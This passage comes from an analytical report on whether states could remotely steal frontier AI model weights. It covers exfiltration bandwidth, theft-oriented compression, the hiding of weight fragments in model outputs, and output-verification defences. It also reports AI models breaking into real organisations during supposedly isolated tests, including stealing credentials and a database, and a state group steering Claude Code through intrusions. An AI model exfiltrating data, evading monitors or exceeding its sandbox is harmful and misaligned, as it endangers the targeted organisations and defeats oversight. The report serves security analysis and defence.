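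The figures on who found intrusions have the same gap. In 2025, 52% of the victims in Mandiant's investigations first found the evidence themselves. That total excludes companies that noticed nothing and received no warning, so it doesn't show what share of all intrusions companies detect.

Some intruders leave before anyone looks for them. In several BRICKSTORM cases, the backdoor was already gone from the victims' machines, and investigators found it only in old backups. Without backups from the right months, they might have found no trace of it.

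## What the record says about stealing AI model weights

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The case that a state could do so remotely is an inference from other thefts:

1. State intruders have remotely reached signing keys and source code at technology firms.
2. AI developers guard their weights with similar people and similar systems.
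3. So state intruders could remotely reach model weights.

This argument by analogy is only as strong as the resemblance between weights and the other assets. Its conclusion also covers only reaching the weights, not stealing them. An intruder can copy a signing key in an instant, but still has to get terabytes of weights out of the data centre.

### Code, keys and live systems

The first premise is better supported for source code than for keys. Microsoft and F5 both confirmed that intruders had downloaded source code, and investigators found the BRICKSTORM intruders copying repositories at several companies. Storm-0558 had one of Microsoft's signing keys, but nobody has traced how it left the company, and the same is true of ConnectWise's credential.

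Two other intrusions more closely resemble what stealing weights would require. At SolarWinds, a state group got into the build system, and at Safe{Wallet}, North Korean hackers went from a developer's laptop to the files behind the live site. Both groups reached the systems that deliver the company's product, and an AI company's weights are in systems of that kind.

### How weights differ from keys and code

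The second premise needs more care, because a company can use weights without letting many people read them.

| | Signing key | Source code | Model weights | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs access | A login service; staff seldom need to read it | Often thousands of engineers | The machines that run the model, and some staff | Defender, compared with code |
| How often the company copies it | Rarely | Onto engineers' computers all the time | Onto each group of machines that runs the model | Attacker, compared with keys |
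| Where it is | A signing service, ideally inside an HSM | Repositories and laptops | Data centres, some of them owned by other firms | Attacker, compared with keys |
| Size | A few lines | About 600 gigabytes on one Google server | Terabytes | Defender |
| After a theft | The company can cancel it | The company can't take it back | The company can't take it back | Attacker, compared with keys |

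RAND points out that most people who use a model don't need to read the weights freely. A researcher can run a test through an interface that returns only the results. Programmers, by contrast, have to read source code to change it. The Aurora intruders reportedly reached Google's code through developers' computers that already had access. The same method would get an intruder much less at an AI developer whose staff could use the weights only through such interfaces.

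RAND considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights, because the architecture is smaller and more people need to know it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the point to research ideas, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Some of these ideas can leak in a brief conversation.

A developer with a popular model has to run it on many machines at once, which gives an attacker more copies to target, and it may rent those machines. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, an account of the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public, the company relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing infrastructure. The security of its models therefore depends partly on these suppliers. State groups have repeatedly broken into Microsoft, though Microsoft has not reported that any of them reached a customer's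 model weights.

A weight thief is also less likely to be discovered afterwards. Storm-0558 had to use its key on Microsoft's servers, where the State Department noticed the intrusion. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, and the developer's customers would see nothing unusual. The developer's best chance of catching the thief is before the transfer ends.

### Getting terabytes out

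Compressing a file shortens its transfer in proportion. Suppose that a model's weights fill 2 terabytes:

| Connection out of the data centre | Uncompressed | Compressed to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of proposed requirements for resisting the most capable states, calls for hardware that caps how fast data can leave the isolated area where the weights are kept. The cap works even if nobody has noticed the intruder. The standard also adds monitoring and suggests sending out less data, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

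A cap delays a patient intruder but does not stop one. APT1 took data from one victim at an average of about 2 megabits per second for ten months. The BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, more than twice the 185 days in the example. So the cap has to be low enough that the developer would probably find the intruder before the theft was complete.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression designed for theft can significantly shorten the time needed to transfer model weights and make success more likely. A thief can compress the weights more heavily than a company serving customers can, because slow unpacking matters less to the thief. The paper also studies three defences: making weights harder to compress, changing them over time, and adding a watermark, which would help only after a theft, by identifying the stolen copy.

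The standard states that a cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the output the service has to send. That may not be true of a busy service. One megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens of plain text a second, enough for 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A company with millions of users would need thousands of such connections or much faster ones, and an intruder who controlled many of them could send a different piece of the model through each.

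An intruder could also hide pieces of the weights in seemingly ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's output to catch this. The checks are meant to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, which again helps only a developer that is watching for theft.

The large size of model weights is therefore an advantage for the defender, though none of the thefts of keys or code tested it. Size protects the weights only if the developer has built its network to make use of that advantage.

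### Intrusions at AI developers

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that, in early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology but did not get into the systems where it builds and keeps its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If so, this was a remote theft of research ideas, but it is not evidence of what states can do. OpenAI had told its staff and its board but not the public, so the incident was missing from the public record for more than a year.

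The 2026 theft from Meta involved source code. *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 13 October that hackers had used stolen credentials to enter the company's GitHub repositories. Meta told SecurityWeek that its internal systems were not breached. According to Cybernews' *Personal data stolen from Meta’s GitHub*, the credential belonged to one employee, and the hackers took mostly business data, including code associated with some of Meta's products.

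Cybernews does not say who was responsible, and nothing in Meta's statement suggests it was a state. Meta said its investigation with GitHub had found no evidence that the hackers specifically wanted Meta's data, which fits opportunists better than spies. Meta also said it had replaced secrets found in the repositories. There is no report that the hackers used these secrets to gain further access or that the stolen files included weights.

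The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a different kind of lapse, which Anthropic disclosed. An access path to some of the company's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported that nobody took weights or breached its core networks. Being able to use a model is very different from having its weights, but the episode is a small piece of evidence for the second premise, since an AI developer also left a route open for weeks without knowing.

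These companies worry about people as well as networks. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its own employees. The article also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. Anthropic says in its filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more to try.

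### Khanna's letters and the missing theft

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights, and for details of their defences. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper published in French translation, was the first to describe the letters. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters.

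Khanna wrote that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. That exaggerates how easy the file would be to copy, and China would still need the computing power to run the model at scale. But he was asking for the right information. A list of failed attempts would be especially useful because it would show which barriers held, and companies almost never disclose such attempts.

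Alper wrote that there are few known cases in which malicious actors may have stolen weights. The number depends partly on what counts as theft. RAND mentions at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, and cites news reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. RAND calls these incidents leaks and does not attribute them to a state.

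No state theft of model weights is on record, possibly because developers' defences worked or states did not try very hard. A state may also have stolen weights without anyone noticing, or the victim may have kept the theft quiet.

Some evidence suggests that China has had a cheaper alternative to stealing weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI report in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with their government's awareness. The agencies say that distillation on this scale saves a developer considerable time and money. It doesn't produce a copy of the original model, so a state might still want the weights, but less urgently. The absence of a publicly known theft is therefore weak evidence that the weights are well protected.

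### What RAND expects of a determined state

RAND relied on experts instead of past cases. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined five security levels. The fourth level should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers. The fifth is the only level at which RAND says a company could "plausibly" claim to stop most of those powers' top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged that adequate security would take investment "well beyond" what AI developers seemed likely to make. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues still called protecting weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

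RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Its feasibility scores are rounded averages of estimates by such experts, most of whom commented on fewer than half of the 38 attack routes. The scores are informed guesses that nobody has tested by trying to steal a model.

RAND's assessment is not fully independent of the historical record. For each route, RAND looked for a real attack on some digital system that had succeeded that way. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary, lists zero-days and stolen credentials among the routes, and both appear throughout the cases from Aurora onwards. The assessment therefore can't count as a second proof that the analogy holds, but it adds the judgement of people who know how AI developers work and a few methods that several experts said states had used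 in secret.

Dan Lahav, one of RAND's co-authors, is the chief executive of Irregular, according to the company's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular works on AI security, so it stands to gain if developers spend more on security.

### Whether AI makes the attack cheaper

The older cases took skilled people months. If AI can do some of that work, more groups could attempt a theft and a state could attempt many at once.

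In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into carrying out break-ins. The company estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. According to NDTV Profit, the later filing describes about 30 targets and a limited number of successful intrusions.

Security researchers criticised the report because it contained no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that other companies could have used to check the story or look for the same group. The objection is fair, because Anthropic was describing the misuse of its own product and outsiders had to take the estimate of 80 to 90% on trust. Anthropic did volunteer that Claude had sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output. The case is reasonable evidence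 that a state group has used an AI for much of its work, but weak evidence that this lets a group break into systems it couldn't otherwise reach.

According to Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, as described in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic*, a group whose methods match Midnight Blizzard's built a system that detects when security software has flagged its malicious code, then rewrites the code until it goes undetected again. This too is Anthropic's account alone. Defenders often recognise an intruder by tools it has used before, and that clue is much less useful if the intruder can rewrite them with almost no effort.

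AI models have also broken into real companies unintentionally. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had done so during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Claude stole credentials and a database from one organisation. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, within hours. These incidents are in one way better evidence than GTG-1002, because the developers were admitting their own mistakes. But only a handful of Anthropic's 141,006 tests led to a break-in, so the incidents don't show that a model would succeed against a chosen target.

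The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models under more controlled conditions, including on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The result suggests that AI can carry out a long intrusion at a company like Marlow, which wasn't watching for intruders. It doesn't show whether a model could stay hidden for weeks at a company that was watching, or move terabytes past a cap on outgoing data.

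AI probably does more to reduce the effort each intrusion attempt takes than to raise its chance of success. Storm-0940's use of ARTEX fits this, since the group guessed passwords at great speed and failed, then got in with a stolen credential. The saved effort still matters to an AI developer, because an intruder who can make thousands of attempts needs only one to work.

### An insider could look like a hacker

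Even if every theft in the record took place, some may not have been remote. A bribed engineer could hand over a password, and the logs would show an outsider using it. Microsoft couldn't rule out that an insider took its signing key, and Google investigated its own staff after the Aurora attack.

This seriously weakens the evidence about keys. It has much less effect on the cases in which investigators traced the intruders step by step, such as Midnight Blizzard's route to Microsoft's mailboxes or the malicious program on the Safe{Wallet} developer's Mac. An insider would have had little to add in those cases. Even without the doubtful cases, there is good evidence that states reach source code and live systems from outside.

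The objection matters more for deciding how to protect weights. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns investors about both state hackers and insiders, including employees under pressure from others. A cap on outgoing data or an interface that never releases the weights file hinders both groups, while a better phishing filter hinders only the outside hackers.

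### Most attempts never become public

The published cases leave out most attacks that failed and all the thefts that nobody noticed. Omitting failed attacks makes defences look worse than they are, while omitting unnoticed thefts makes them look better, and nobody can say which omission is larger. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, made a similar point about hacking by AI, telling Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic had found its incidents "because they started looking for them".

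The first premise still holds, because it needs only a few well-documented cases. But any estimate of the chance that a given developer will have its weights stolen this year is mostly a guess.

Public information about intrusions may also be getting scarcer. The Cyber Safety Review Board could question companies and publish what it learned, and Microsoft corrected its mistaken account of the signing key only after the board had asked repeatedly. In January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon's intrusions into American telecommunications companies. F5 and ConnectWise have since disclosed that they were breached, but neither has publicly explained how the intruders first got in. If a state had stolen a model's weights in 2026, outsiders might have had to rely on what the developer chose to disclose.

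### Better defences than the victims had

Many of the victims made avoidable mistakes. Microsoft left an old key working and a test account without multi-factor authentication, and Cloudflare forgot to replace four credentials. Avoiding such mistakes would not necessarily make an AI developer safe.

These large companies made the mistakes despite having skilled security staff, and AI developers have made comparable ones. Anthropic's tests had been reaching the internet since April 2026, and the company found out in July only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many security specialists would call that "sloppy". Companies don't keep their weights in test environments, but the people and habits involved in securing both may be much the same.

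The objection has more force against the second premise if a developer protects its weights far better than everything else, which it can't do for every employee's account but might do for a few files. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings designed for this, with strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. No case in the public record tested anything like these buildings, so past break-ins are weak evidence of how well they would resist an attack. They are much better evidence about a developer that guards its weights roughly as other firms guard their source code. RAND's design also has limited connectivity and fixed software, which would be awkward for a company that sells access to its models all day and replaces them every few months.
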